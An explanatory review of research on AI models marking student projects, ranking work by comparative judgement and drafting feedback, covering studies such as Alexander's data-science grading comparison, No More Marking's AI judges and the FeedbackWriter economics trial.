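The model that ranked the science projects most accurately scored them an average of 27 points lower than humans did. GPT-4.1 mini's average score was within a point of the human average, but its ranking was slightly less accurate, at 42%. As with the physics essays, a model's marks can be about right overall even when it ranks the work poorly.

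A ranking accuracy of 59% is harder to judge, because Jia and colleagues don't define a correct ranking. Their measure is probably stricter than putting pairs of projects in the right order, since guessing would get half of the pairs right and most models scored below 50%. Almost all the science and technology percentages are multiples of one-nineteenth, which suggests that the researchers ranked only 19 projects in each of these subjects. If so, a single project changes the result by about five percentage points.

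In another test, which is easier to interpret, they cut off the last quarter of each report. One Gemini 2.5 model still gave scores close to those humans had given the complete projects, and it produced reasonable-sounding explanations for incomplete reports. A teacher would expect a marker to notice that the end was missing.

The models often marked a simplified version of the project. For the main test, the researchers replaced the science videos with summaries and picked out the most important code by hand. Several models could process only text. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the original videos than with text or still images made from them, possibly because the conversion lost information.

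All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. There is little published evidence on how 2026 models mark whole projects.

### Children's paintings

The *ArtMentor* system (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model list what is in a picture before scoring it, which keeps reading and judging separate. In the study, GPT-4o listed the objects and named the style in each of 20 artworks by children in the first two years of primary school. Five art teachers corrected the lists, and the model then scored each picture on nine qualities, such as realism, colour contrast and imagination.

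GPT-4o read the pictures fairly well. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there, was 0.88 out of 1. It missed objects more often than it reported false ones, and it mistook some Chinese ink paintings for watercolours. The rank correlation between its scores and the teachers' was 0.94 for realism but only 0.52 for imagination. The teachers had already corrected the list of objects, so misreading is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

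Even 0.94 is weak evidence that the model can judge realism, because the teachers edited the model's scores instead of scoring independently. The low agreement on imagination is more informative, because the teachers departed from the model's scores even though they had seen them. The teachers could also listen to recordings of the children explaining their pictures, and a child's account of why the house is upside down could well change a teacher's mark for imagination.

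A more recent result looks much stronger. *Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 with expert creativity scores on 200 test pictures, and an average error of about 4 points out of 100. The researchers had trained the model on teachers' feedback and supplied a written description with each picture. They found the descriptions critical for interpreting ambiguous parts of children's drawings, just as descriptions helped with the maths drawings. A teacher who uploads a photograph to a general chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

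### Slides, talks and prototypes

There is much less evidence for other formats, where researchers have mostly described systems. *AISSA Demo* (2026) presents a tool that marks the slides for a talk against a rubric and writes feedback. *OASIS* (2026) describes a platform that marks recordings with the help of transcripts, but the five contributions the paper lists are about the design of the software, not the accuracy of its marks.

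A slide file also leaves out much of what teachers assess in a talk. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) includes a 15-item rubric for undergraduates, in which eight items concern the speaker's performance, including voice, eye contact, autonomy and handling of questions. A transcript would capture the answers to questions but not eye contact.

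Video can supply some of this. *MOSAIC-F* (Becerra, Andres and colleagues, 2025) combines video and audio with measurements of gaze, movement and heart rate to give students feedback on their talks. But it also uses human assessments, so its feedback isn't evidence that a model alone can judge a talk.

Direct tests of AI grading on portfolios and physical prototypes are hard to find. The closest is *Human or AI?* (Khan, 2025), an exploratory study of posters from a design course. AI and instructor scores agreed poorly on how well students had understood users' feelings and problems, and slightly better on visual communication. A poster only describes a design, though, and even a photograph of a model bridge doesn't show how much weight the bridge can hold. A teacher who wants to mark that has to load it.

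Some of what teachers mark isn't in the finished work. The criteria for PBLBench include planning and personal growth, which a marker with only the final files has to infer from what the student says about them. A group report doesn't show who did the work, or how much help came from a parent or a chatbot. Better image recognition won't provide this information. Drafts, version histories and recorded explanations can provide some of it, but students may leave things out of those too. A teacher who has watched the group work, or who asks each student about the project, has evidence that the model lacks.

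## Subjective judgement: marking projects that have no single right answer

Suppose a teacher scores two student projects. One has an original question but a shaky analysis, and gets 9 out of 10 for originality and 5 for rigour. The other is a careful analysis of a familiar question, and gets 6 and 8. If originality carries 60% of the weight, the original project scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.8. If rigour carries 60%, the careful one scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. So two competent teachers can agree about every strength and weakness and still rank the projects in opposite orders.

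Marking is *subjective* to the extent that the mark depends on judgements about which competent markers can reasonably differ, such as how much originality is worth. No missing fact would settle that question, whereas a teacher who overlooks a page has made a mistake that someone can correct by pointing out the page.

### Judgement and error

Exam appeals in England distinguish marking errors from legitimate differences in judgement. Ofqual's *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* (2016) allows a reviewer to change a mark only if nobody could reasonably have awarded it. Errors include failing to mark part of an answer and marking far more strictly than a trained examiner could justify. But two trained examiners will often give different marks without either making a mistake, and the reviewer must not replace one such mark with the other. Ofqual (2014) found that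 candidates who moved up a grade on appeal gained only one or two marks on average. That is within the normal tolerance for marking, so the original mark was often no more wrong than the new one.

Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, examined why experienced examiners disagree. They had examiners mark or review scripts in biology and English language, then discuss answers that had received different marks. They sorted the causes into two kinds of error and two kinds of legitimate uncertainty:

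- **Procedural error:** the examiner skips a page or applies the wrong mark scheme.
- **Attentional error:** the examiner misreads a word or mistypes a mark.
- **Inferential uncertainty:** the answer leaves room for different readings of what the student meant or understood.
- **Definitional uncertainty:** examiners differ about what counts as quality, and the mark scheme doesn't settle it.

Of the 56 English answers the researchers discussed, 46 involved definitional uncertainty and only two involved attentional error, though an answer could involve more than one cause. For example, some candidates spelled difficult words correctly and easy ones wrongly, but the mark scheme only described a progression from simple to complex spelling. The researchers chose these answers because they were hard to mark, so the proportions don't describe exam marking in general.

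It can also be hard to tell judgement from error. Some examiners guessed from the handwriting that a candidate was a boy, or expected a certain mark because of how the page looked. Morin and colleagues class these shortcuts under inferential uncertainty, but acknowledge that some of the resulting marks might be errors. A guess about the candidate's sex is not a reasonable judgement of the writing.

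### Models and teaching assistants on 56 projects

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compares how seven models and human teaching assistants graded real student work. The assignment, for third-year statistics students, is unusually open. Students choose a question, find or create a dataset, write the code to clean and analyse it, and explain their findings in a paper. The comparison covers 56 projects and 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

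| Model | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.3 | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.0 | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27.7 | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Opus's marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks but the second-largest error. Its bias was almost as large as its average error, so it hardly ever gave a project a higher mark than the teaching assistant did. If the teaching assistants' average had been 75, Opus's would have been about 34. Haiku had nearly the smallest error but the lowest correlation, so its marks were closer to the teaching assistants' than Opus's were, but a weaker guide to which projects were better.

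A marker has to decide which projects are better and how good a project must be to earn a particular mark. Alexander's rubric gives up to 10 points for a discussion of what the paper did, what it teaches us about the world, its weaknesses and what remains to be learned. Two markers might agree on which of two students' discussions is better, but one might give them 8 and 6 by the standard of third-year work while the other gives them 4 and 2 by the standard of published research. An average difference of less than two points per item is enough to produce a gap of 41 points over 22 items.

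The teaching assistants presumably knew what to expect of students on the course, some of whom had never written code before. Alexander's grading prompt contains the assignment and the rubric, but no marked projects to show a model the course's standard. This may explain much of the harshness, though Alexander did not test it.

The models also graded the students' projects without an execution report, which records whether the code ran and the paper turned into a PDF. They had this report when they graded projects written by other models. Alexander also slightly modified the rubric for the students' projects. Several items in the original rubric earn nothing if the paper doesn't produce a PDF, so a model without the report may have to guess whether it did. Either change could have affected the bias. Opus and GPT-6 Sol can give high marks, since they gave one AI-written project averages of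 82 and 92 when they had the report.

Adding 41 points to all of Opus's marks would remove the bias, but Opus would still rank the projects only fairly well. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that Opus and the teaching assistants put about 76% of pairs of projects in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 56 projects, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.84, so we can't conclude from the study that Opus ranks projects better than most of the other models. Alexander also reports no second set of human marks, so we don't know how often two teaching assistants would have agreed.

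### If there is no correct mark, can a model be accurate?

Some people would object to calling any of this "error". Their argument runs:

1. Open-ended work has no correct mark.
2. A mark can be accurate only if there is a correct mark for it to match.
3. Therefore, a model cannot mark open-ended work accurately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the same reasoning applies to teachers. If the argument is right, nobody can mark a project accurately, and there is no reason here to prefer a teacher's mark to a model's.

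The argument also relies on an ambiguity in its first premise. "No correct mark" can mean that several marks are defensible, which Ofqual accepts for many questions, or that no mark would be wrong, which is much harder to believe. *Can you find the AI howler?*, a post by the British assessment company No More Marking, describes early trials in which a model gave the weaker of two pieces of writing the higher score. Every human reviewer who saw the pair disagreed. The company points out that some decisions are "plain wrong", whatever one thinks about the philosophy of marking.

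In the study, Alexander planted a different fault in each of seven copies of an AI-written project that had scored well. One copy presented random numbers generated by its code as real data from the US Geological Survey. The rubric gives zero for invented data. Six models gave the project zero, but Haiku gave it 100. No view about the relative importance of originality and rigour could justify Haiku's mark. Another copy had a false headline finding, which lowered the models' average mark only from 95 to 92. A teacher might defend a small deduction, but three models made none.

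A mark can therefore count as accurate if it falls within the range that reasonable markers would give. If that range is 62 to 70 for a project, 64 and 68 are both accurate and 27 is not. By that standard, marks that average 41 points below the teaching assistants' are inaccurate, unless the teaching assistants were extremely generous.

If a British university essay could reasonably get anything from 67 to 72, whether it earns a first or an upper second depends on the marker's judgement, and agreement figures can't show which mark is right. A three-mark difference between a model and a teacher within that range may not be an error by either of them.

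Another reply is that markers learn shared standards through training and standardisation, so the correct mark could be the one they would settle on. In the English meetings that Morin and colleagues observed, the other examiners usually deferred to the principal examiner, who had the final say. A standard set this way is partly a convention, but students' grades depend on it, and a model's marks can match it or differ from it.

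However, a group of graders can overlook a good minority view. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners read the grading rules differently. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. A candidate whose answer appeals to only one examiner in three has some chance of being marked by that examiner, but may lose that chance if the same model marks everyone.

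Markers who can't agree on a number may still agree on which project is better. This works when one project is better in every respect, because the order is then the same however markers weight the criteria. It fails when projects are good in different ways, like the original and careful ones above. Ranking is still subjective, but it doesn't require markers to agree on how good a project has to be to earn 70.

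### Comparative judgement

*Comparative judgement* assesses work without giving each piece a mark. A judge sees two pieces and chooses the better one, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a scale. The method goes back to the law of comparative judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It suits essays and other work whose qualities are hard to list in advance. *A holistic look at creativity* (Zhu, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate pupils' design ideas and prototypes.

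A common choice of statistical model is Bradley–Terry. It gives each piece *i* a quality score θ*ᵢ* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Two pieces with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A piece scored one unit higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one scored two units higher wins 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the judges' choices most likely. A class of 30 essays has 435 possible pairs, but the judges need to compare only some of them, because each result carries information about the other essays. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model can place A above C before anyone has compared them.

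Adding the same number to every θ changes none of the probabilities, so the choices show how far apart the essays are but not how good they are overall. The best essay in a weak class comes top, just as the best one in a strong class does. To turn the scale into grades, someone has to use an outside standard, such as essays that already have agreed marks.

This can be an advantage when a school changes models, since a new model that marks more harshly may still choose the same winners. But comparison doesn't always give a better order than direct marking. Two studies reached different results:

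- Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, which practising lawyers then judged. The order from their comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for their rubric scores. The difference was smaller for single judgements, where the lawyers favoured the intended winner 67% of the time by comparison and 54% by rubric. Comparison also did better when models were the judges.
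- Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, assess 232 papers submitted to an AI conference. Its direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human reviewers' scores, and the best comparison method had 0.41.

The main problem with Huang and Zhou's direct scores was that they were too high. The model rejected only 4% of the papers that humans had rated below the acceptance threshold, while the best comparison method rejected 66%. Huang and Zhou then took all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same proportion of papers as the human scores did. Direct scoring now agreed slightly better with the human decisions than comparison did, though both agreed poorly, with kappas of 0.11 and 0.08. Most of comparison's apparent advantage had come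 from where its scores fell relative to the original cut-off. Researchers can correct overly generous scores much more easily by moving the cut-off than by switching to comparison.

Neither study used student work, and they used different models and material, so they don't show which method would rank student projects better. Alexander suggests adding pairwise comparison to the rubric for data-science projects, but did not test it.

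A comparison also gives students less explanation than a rubric does. A student who scores 4 out of 10 for discussion knows where to improve, but one who loses 12 of 20 comparisons does not. *SoK* concludes that pairwise comparison, as people use it now, is better suited to ranking models than to marking exams. This objection applies only to the current procedure, since judges could give a reason for each criterion and compare the work with fixed examples.

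### AI judges beside teachers

No More Marking sells comparative judgement to schools, and since 2025 it has offered AI judges as well as teachers. *Solving marking at scale!* (No More Marking, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had used the combination on nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%. It says teachers see each piece twice with that mix, which implies about 20 comparisons per piece.

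*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that two people judging creative writing choose the same winner about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Christodoulou is No More Marking's director of education and Wheadon is its chief executive. Their figures are consistent with the company's earlier results, reported in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. In an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in years 7 to 9, the AI agreed with 83% of teachers' 133,983 decisions. Serious disagreements, of more than 80 points on a scale from about 300 to 700, occurred in 0.24% of the decisions.

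The samples are very large and the small gap between 83% and 85% is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that one AI judgement is nearly as good as one teacher's. The company compares each teacher's decision with a scale that combines many AI judgements, which removes some of the chance error. The percentage also depends on which pairs the judges see, because nearly everyone agrees when one piece is much better than the other.

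No More Marking also has evidence that doesn't depend on agreement over particular pairs. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that pupils' scores from AI judges in year 3 correlated well with their scores from human judges in year 2. With comparative judgement, the company routinely sees correlations above 0.7 between one assessment and the next. It saw a correlation of only 0.5 when it asked a model for marks directly, but it tried this earlier, so improvements in the models may account for part of the difference.

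The same update contains two less favourable results. AI judges agreed with teachers on only 77% of decisions in history, where content matters as well as writing. In year 3 writing, schools that chose AI judges had the same average score as schools that chose human ones, but a narrower spread (a standard deviation of 39 against 46). The two groups had different pupils, which may explain the narrower spread, but it isn't clear that comparison has removed the problem of compressed scores.

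No More Marking has also reviewed the largest disagreements between the AI and teachers, and says it has yet to find one in which the AI's judgement was wrong. It blames people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. But the company and its customers decided who was right, and a review of disagreements can't find errors that the AI and teachers share. The company also doesn't count mistakes in reading as errors of judgement, though they can make the result just as wrong for the pupil. The AI sometimes improves a pupil's writing as it transcribes it, much as other models "saw" correct answers in wrong maths drawings, and the improved version can then win a comparison the original should have lost.

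*The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI*, from the competing provider RM Compare, objects that agreement is not the same as understanding. A judge can put essays in the right order without understanding writing as a teacher does, but the objection matters if pupils learn to write for the AI. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that if AI rewarded long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach it. Christodoulou has looked for systematic ways to fool the AI judges and found none, but outsiders with more to gain may look harder.

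The company's newest system, Double Marker, uses AI for the order and teachers for the standard. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement*, describe a pilot with 14 secondary schools on mock exams in English language and literature:

1. AI judges compare the answers within each school and place them on a scale.
2. They compare a 20% sample from every school directly, which puts all the schools on one scale.
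3. Teachers mark a sample of their own pupils' answers with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks.
4. A program adjusts the AI's marks to fit the teachers' marks.
5. The system flags large differences for a senior marker, who can override the AI.

Each teacher marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts instead of a whole year group. This is sensible if models behave as they did in Alexander's study, where they were much better at ranking work than at marking it to the right standard. But the sample has to be large enough. If the differences between a model's marks and a teacher's have a standard deviation of 12, a teacher who marks ten projects can estimate the necessary correction only to within about seven marks either way. Marking forty would halve that uncertainty.

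Teachers also can't tell from the sample whether the AI has undervalued an unusual answer that none of them marked. Christodoulou and Wheadon call the pilot very successful and say that heads of department found the marks accurate, but give no figures for how closely the final marks matched independent marking of scripts outside the sample.

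## Feedback: are the comments correct, and do they help students learn?

Unlike a mark or a place in a ranking, a comment can tell a student what to do next, but it can also go wrong in ways that a mark can't. Suppose an economics student writes a paragraph saying that a tax on farm water will reduce the demand for water. Economists use *demand* for the whole relationship between the price and the amount people want to buy. The tax raises the price, which lowers the *quantity demanded*, but demand stays the same. A teacher would give the paragraph 1 mark out of 2.

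One model also correctly gives the paragraph a 1, but its comment is to say who bears the cost of the tax, which the student has already done. Another model correctly explains the confusion about demand but wrongly gives the paragraph a 0. Close agreement with teachers' marks is therefore weak evidence that a model's comments are good.

Useful feedback has four properties:

- It is true of the work.
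- It addresses what matters. A note about a spelling mistake might be true, but it would leave the economics uncorrected.
- The student can act on it. "Be more precise" points to the right fault without saying how to fix it.
- The student learns from it. "Replace 'demand' with 'quantity demanded'" is true, important and easy to follow, but a student can make the change without understanding it.

Researchers can check whether a comment is correct by reading it alongside the student's work, and whether the student acted on it by comparing drafts. To find out whether the student learned anything, they need to give a later test that the student takes without the comment, and few studies include one.

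### How often are the comments wrong?

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in about 7% of a model's comments on students' answers to 38 statistics exam tasks. The rate was 11% for comments on wrong answers, where students most need correct feedback, and under 3% for comments on right ones. In several cases, the model treated answers as mistakes when students had used an intermediate value supplied by the exam.

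*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that feedback harms students most when it tells them a wrong answer is right, because they find this error harder to detect.

Figures for programming look better, but they depend on who checks the comments. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged 442 AI-written comments and labelled 2.0% incorrect and 5.4% vague. A model may miss errors it would make itself. The students also received AI-generated test cases, which are inputs meant to expose a fault in a program, and the researchers could check these by running them. Only 66% worked as intended. Even the correct solution failed another 24%, so students could not learn from failing those tests whether their own programs were wrong. Writing a test case is a different task from writing a comment, but the contrast is a reason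 to be careful with error rates that come from another model.

Students' ratings aren't a safe check either. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) examined the AI comments that students had rated poor. Twelve criticised a way of writing code that the course materials used, and seven reported no problems in a program that was failing its tests. But three were correct, and the students had used them to fix their programs.

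### A trial in an economics course

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured what students did with the comments they received. They built a tool called FeedbackWriter, which drafts comments for teaching assistants, and tested it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The trial involved 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays, counting first and final drafts separately.

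Each essay had a rubric of about 35 items, most of them ideas that the essay had to contain. For each item, GPT-4o does three things:

1. It finds the sentences in the essay that bear on the item.
2. It judges whether the essay meets the item.
3. It drafts a comment, with praise if the essay meets the item and a guiding question if it doesn't.

The assistant sees the highlighted sentences, the judgement and the draft comment next to the essay, along with a comment that instructors wrote for earlier students. The assistant can reverse the judgement, edit either comment or write a new one. The boxes for the final comment and score stay empty until the assistant fills them, so an AI comment can't reach a student just because nobody deleted it.

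The model's draft comments tend to be specific. A draft for an essay about expensive medicine included the question, "What would happen if insulin were priced at its marginal cost?" An assistant working without the tool, commenting on the same rubric item in another essay, told the student to consider the solutions discussed in class.

Lu and colleagues used a *crossover* design. They randomly assigned the assistants, together with their class sections, to two groups. For the first essay, one group used FeedbackWriter and the other used the same screen and rubric without AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second essay, so a strict assistant or a strong class could not favour one condition throughout. Students wrote a draft, received comments, and revised it. They could take a test for extra credit the day after the final draft was due.

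| | With FeedbackWriter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on each first draft, essay 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments on each first draft, essay 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Average score for first drafts | 47% | 50% |
| Average score for final drafts | 69% | 67% |
| Average improvement, in points | 23 | 17 |
| Average score on the later test | 59% | 56% |

(The improvements were calculated from unrounded scores.) Lu and colleagues estimate that FeedbackWriter raised the final score by five points, or about two more rubric items, after allowing for the quality of the first draft and for differences between essays, students and assistants. They report a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation) of 0.50, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.

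That comparison probably overstates the effect. The final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so five points is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The published figure presumably comes from dividing by the smaller variation that remains after the statistical adjustments.

The assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it, but they wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many comments on first drafts. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports a similar warning from a British trial that keeping a human in charge of AI marking may not save academics time in the long run.

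The extra comments may explain part of the benefit, since a student with 15 comments has more to work on than one with seven. The wording or choice of the AI's comments may also have mattered. Each critical AI comment that an assistant used was associated with a gain of about half a point in the final draft, while the instructors' stock comments had no detectable effect. But the assistants chose which comments to use, so this difference may reflect the essays rather than the comments.

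The drafts improved, but students didn't do better on the later test. The three-point gap in the table is misleading, because more of the results without FeedbackWriter came from the second test, which was much harder. Once Lu and colleagues allowed for this, they found no significant difference. Their analysis also adjusts for the quality of the final draft, which could hide some learning that came from revising it, but not much. An extra point on the final draft was associated with only 0.09 more points on the test, so a draft that was five points better would predict a test score less than half a point higher.

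Lu and colleagues suggest that students practised each idea too few times for a difference to appear. This is plausible but untested. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* quotes one of the researchers saying that such tools can help students learn more effectively, but the trial supports only a claim about revisions.

The assistants also changed a good deal. They reversed 11.3% of the model's rubric judgements and edited 806 suggested comments after inserting them. They often added a hint when the guiding question was too vague, or pointed to the sentence that needed work. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, they replaced several narrow comments with one broad one. These edits mostly concern what matters and what a student can act on, rather than whether the comment is true. GPT-4.1 rated 97.6% of the final comments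 accurate with FeedbackWriter and 96.0% without it, so assistants working alone made mistakes too. (On a sample, its accuracy ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own.)

### The same model helped to write the comments and scored the essays

The trial's weakest point is that GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same procedure that judges rubric items inside FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues used it because the assistants' scores varied widely, and their scores for first drafts were only provisional. Human scoring is also slow. An expert took more than 13 hours to score 60 essays, and at that rate all 1,366 would take about 300 hours.

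When GPT-4o makes the same mistake in suggesting feedback and in scoring drafts, FeedbackWriter can look better than it is. Suppose a first draft explains why a tax causes *deadweight loss*, the benefit lost when a tax stops worthwhile trades, but GPT-4o misses the explanation. With FeedbackWriter, the assistant may accept GPT-4o's suggestion to ask for one. The student adds a sentence, GPT-4o now counts the item as met, and the score rises even though the first draft already explained the idea. Without FeedbackWriter, the assistant sees nothing wrong and the student changes nothing, so GPT-4o gives neither draft the point.

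Lu and colleagues discuss a different bias, in which a model rates its own text more highly. They argue that it doesn't apply because students wrote the essays and the comments didn't contain the answers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the problem in the deadweight loss example, where the student wrote every word to satisfy the model's reading of the rubric.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o's scores with an expert's on 35 rubric items in each of 60 essays. The scores matched on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements. They therefore differed on an average of more than five items per essay, while the reported benefit of FeedbackWriter is about two. The result can still be right if the errors are equally common in both conditions, because they would then largely cancel out over hundreds of essays.

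The check doesn't show whether GPT-4o scored final drafts too high more often when students had used FeedbackWriter, because Lu and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for all 60 essays. Wrongly crediting just 5% more of the items in the FeedbackWriter drafts could produce the whole five-point gain. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert about as often as GPT-4o did, but different models can share errors, as they did on the psychology assignments.

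The improvement is probably real, because the students received many more comments and the scorer was usually right, but its size is uncertain. People could settle the question by scoring one or two hundred final drafts from each condition without knowing which drafts had received AI-assisted comments. People did mark the later test this way, and FeedbackWriter made no difference to the results.

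### Poor marks but useful comments in a proof course

A mathematical proof can be sound even if it skips steps or differs from the lecturer's, which makes it hard to mark against a model solution. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system using OpenAI's o3-mini each chose a rubric level for every part and could write comments.

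The two assistants rated the quality of the solution at the same level 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with either group on only 33%.

The model had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did, like the model that explained the confusion about demand and gave 0. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

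Thirteen other assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They could also rank the option of writing a new comment. In the 81 rankings that included comments from both human assistants, they put the model's comment first 28 times, the graduate's 25, the undergraduate's 15 and a new comment 13. But they also put the model's comment last 23 times and the graduate's 17, so the model's was more divisive.

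Their explanations suggest this is because they found the model's comments thorough and helpful when a proof had major errors, but too long when it was largely correct. They preferred to start from scratch in 60 of the 112 rankings where neither original assistant had commented, and chose the model's comment in the other 52. The original assistants had probably seen little to say about these answers, whereas the model commented on every one.

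The study was small, covered only one question, and used o3-mini, which is now an old model. It also measured assistants' preferences rather than student learning. But it gives teachers a reason to consider grading and commenting separately, since a model whose marks are too harsh to use may still draft good comments on weak work.

### AI comments compared with a teacher's

The Michigan trial had no group that received AI comments without an assistant's review. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues of 41 studies, compared AI feedback directly with human feedback and found no significant overall difference in learning performance. But the results varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular course.

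*Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 90 students at the University of Zurich to receive comments from a teacher, another student or a version of GPT-4 supplied with the course materials. All the comments followed the same template and arrived a week after submission, and nobody told the students who had written them. Trained coders then scored the revised assignments.

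Students who revised their work using a teacher's comments scored 3.04 out of 4 for argument, compared with 2.59 for those who used the AI's comments, after adjusting for their first drafts (*d* = 0.82). Teachers' comments also led to better referencing and presentation than the AI's, but not better content. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 30 students. The teachers had roughly 30 minutes for each assignment, which is more than many teachers can spare.

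Students, however, rated the AI's comments as fairer than the teachers', at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7. A department that chose its feedback by student satisfaction would have picked the kind that improved arguments least. Students who had a more constructive attitude to feedback gained more from the teachers' comments, so criticism may work best for those who are ready to use it.

Higher-quality comments don't guarantee better revisions either. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive feedback from a teacher or from AI using one of two prompts. The AI comments written with step-by-step prompting scored highest on a rubric for feedback quality, but the students who received them didn't improve their essays significantly more than those who received a teacher's comments. With so few students, the researchers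 could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result fits the argument of *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026), an opinion article that recommends helping students use feedback instead of trying to perfect the comments.

Studies of feedback that combines teacher and AI comments have produced conflicting results. *Evaluating Teacher, AI, and Hybrid Feedback in English Language Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,267 university students in Hong Kong. Essay scores improved most with human feedback, less with combined feedback, and least with AI feedback alone. Students also found combined feedback less motivating than human feedback. By contrast, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites a study of second-language writing in which combined feedback produced larger gains in coherence and grammar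 and reduced students' anxiety. There is no reason to expect the same result from every form of combined feedback, since a teacher may select from AI drafts, a model may rewrite a teacher's comments, or the student may receive both.

The value of AI feedback also depends on what the student would have received otherwise. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) found that online participants learned as much from AI feedback as from educators' feedback. But the educators' feedback was fixed in advance, while the AI responded in real time, an advantage that a teacher reading each answer would also have had. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found that an instructor's feedback led to larger improvements than GPT-4's in a Java course where students didn't know the source.

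AI feedback does better when the alternative is no feedback. Weidlich and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues in which it improved students' revisions and motivation compared with no feedback. Many of these experiments used GPT-4 or similar models, so current models may write better comments. A teacher with half an hour for each essay has good reason to write the comments personally, but one with 150 drafts to return by Friday may be choosing between AI comments and none.

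### Telling students who wrote the comments

Students may judge a comment by its source as well as its content. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, showed 82 psychology students three comments on their own statistics answers. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and the third was the teaching assistant's comment revised by Claude. Students rated all three, learned who had written each, and then rated them again, this time also rating the credibility of each source.

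| Source (ratings out of 5) | Usefulness, before and after | Genuineness, before and after | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.12, 4.03 | 4.11, 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.17, 3.25 | 3.19, 3.32 | 4.18 |
| Assistant's comment revised by AI | 4.03, 3.99 | 3.82, 3.84 | 4.04 |

When students learned that AI had written a comment, they found it less genuine but hardly less useful. They still rated the AI's comments more useful than the human assistants', although they considered the AI a much less credible source (*d* = 1.21). They found the combined comments nearly as credible as the assistants' own, even though Claude had altered every one of them. Each assistant was marking for about 30 students, so they may have written their comments hastily.

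*Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025) found a broader drop in ratings of AI feedback. Among 472 students, disclosing whether feedback came from AI or a human lowered their ratings of AI feedback and increased their preference for human feedback, whatever their subject, level or gender.

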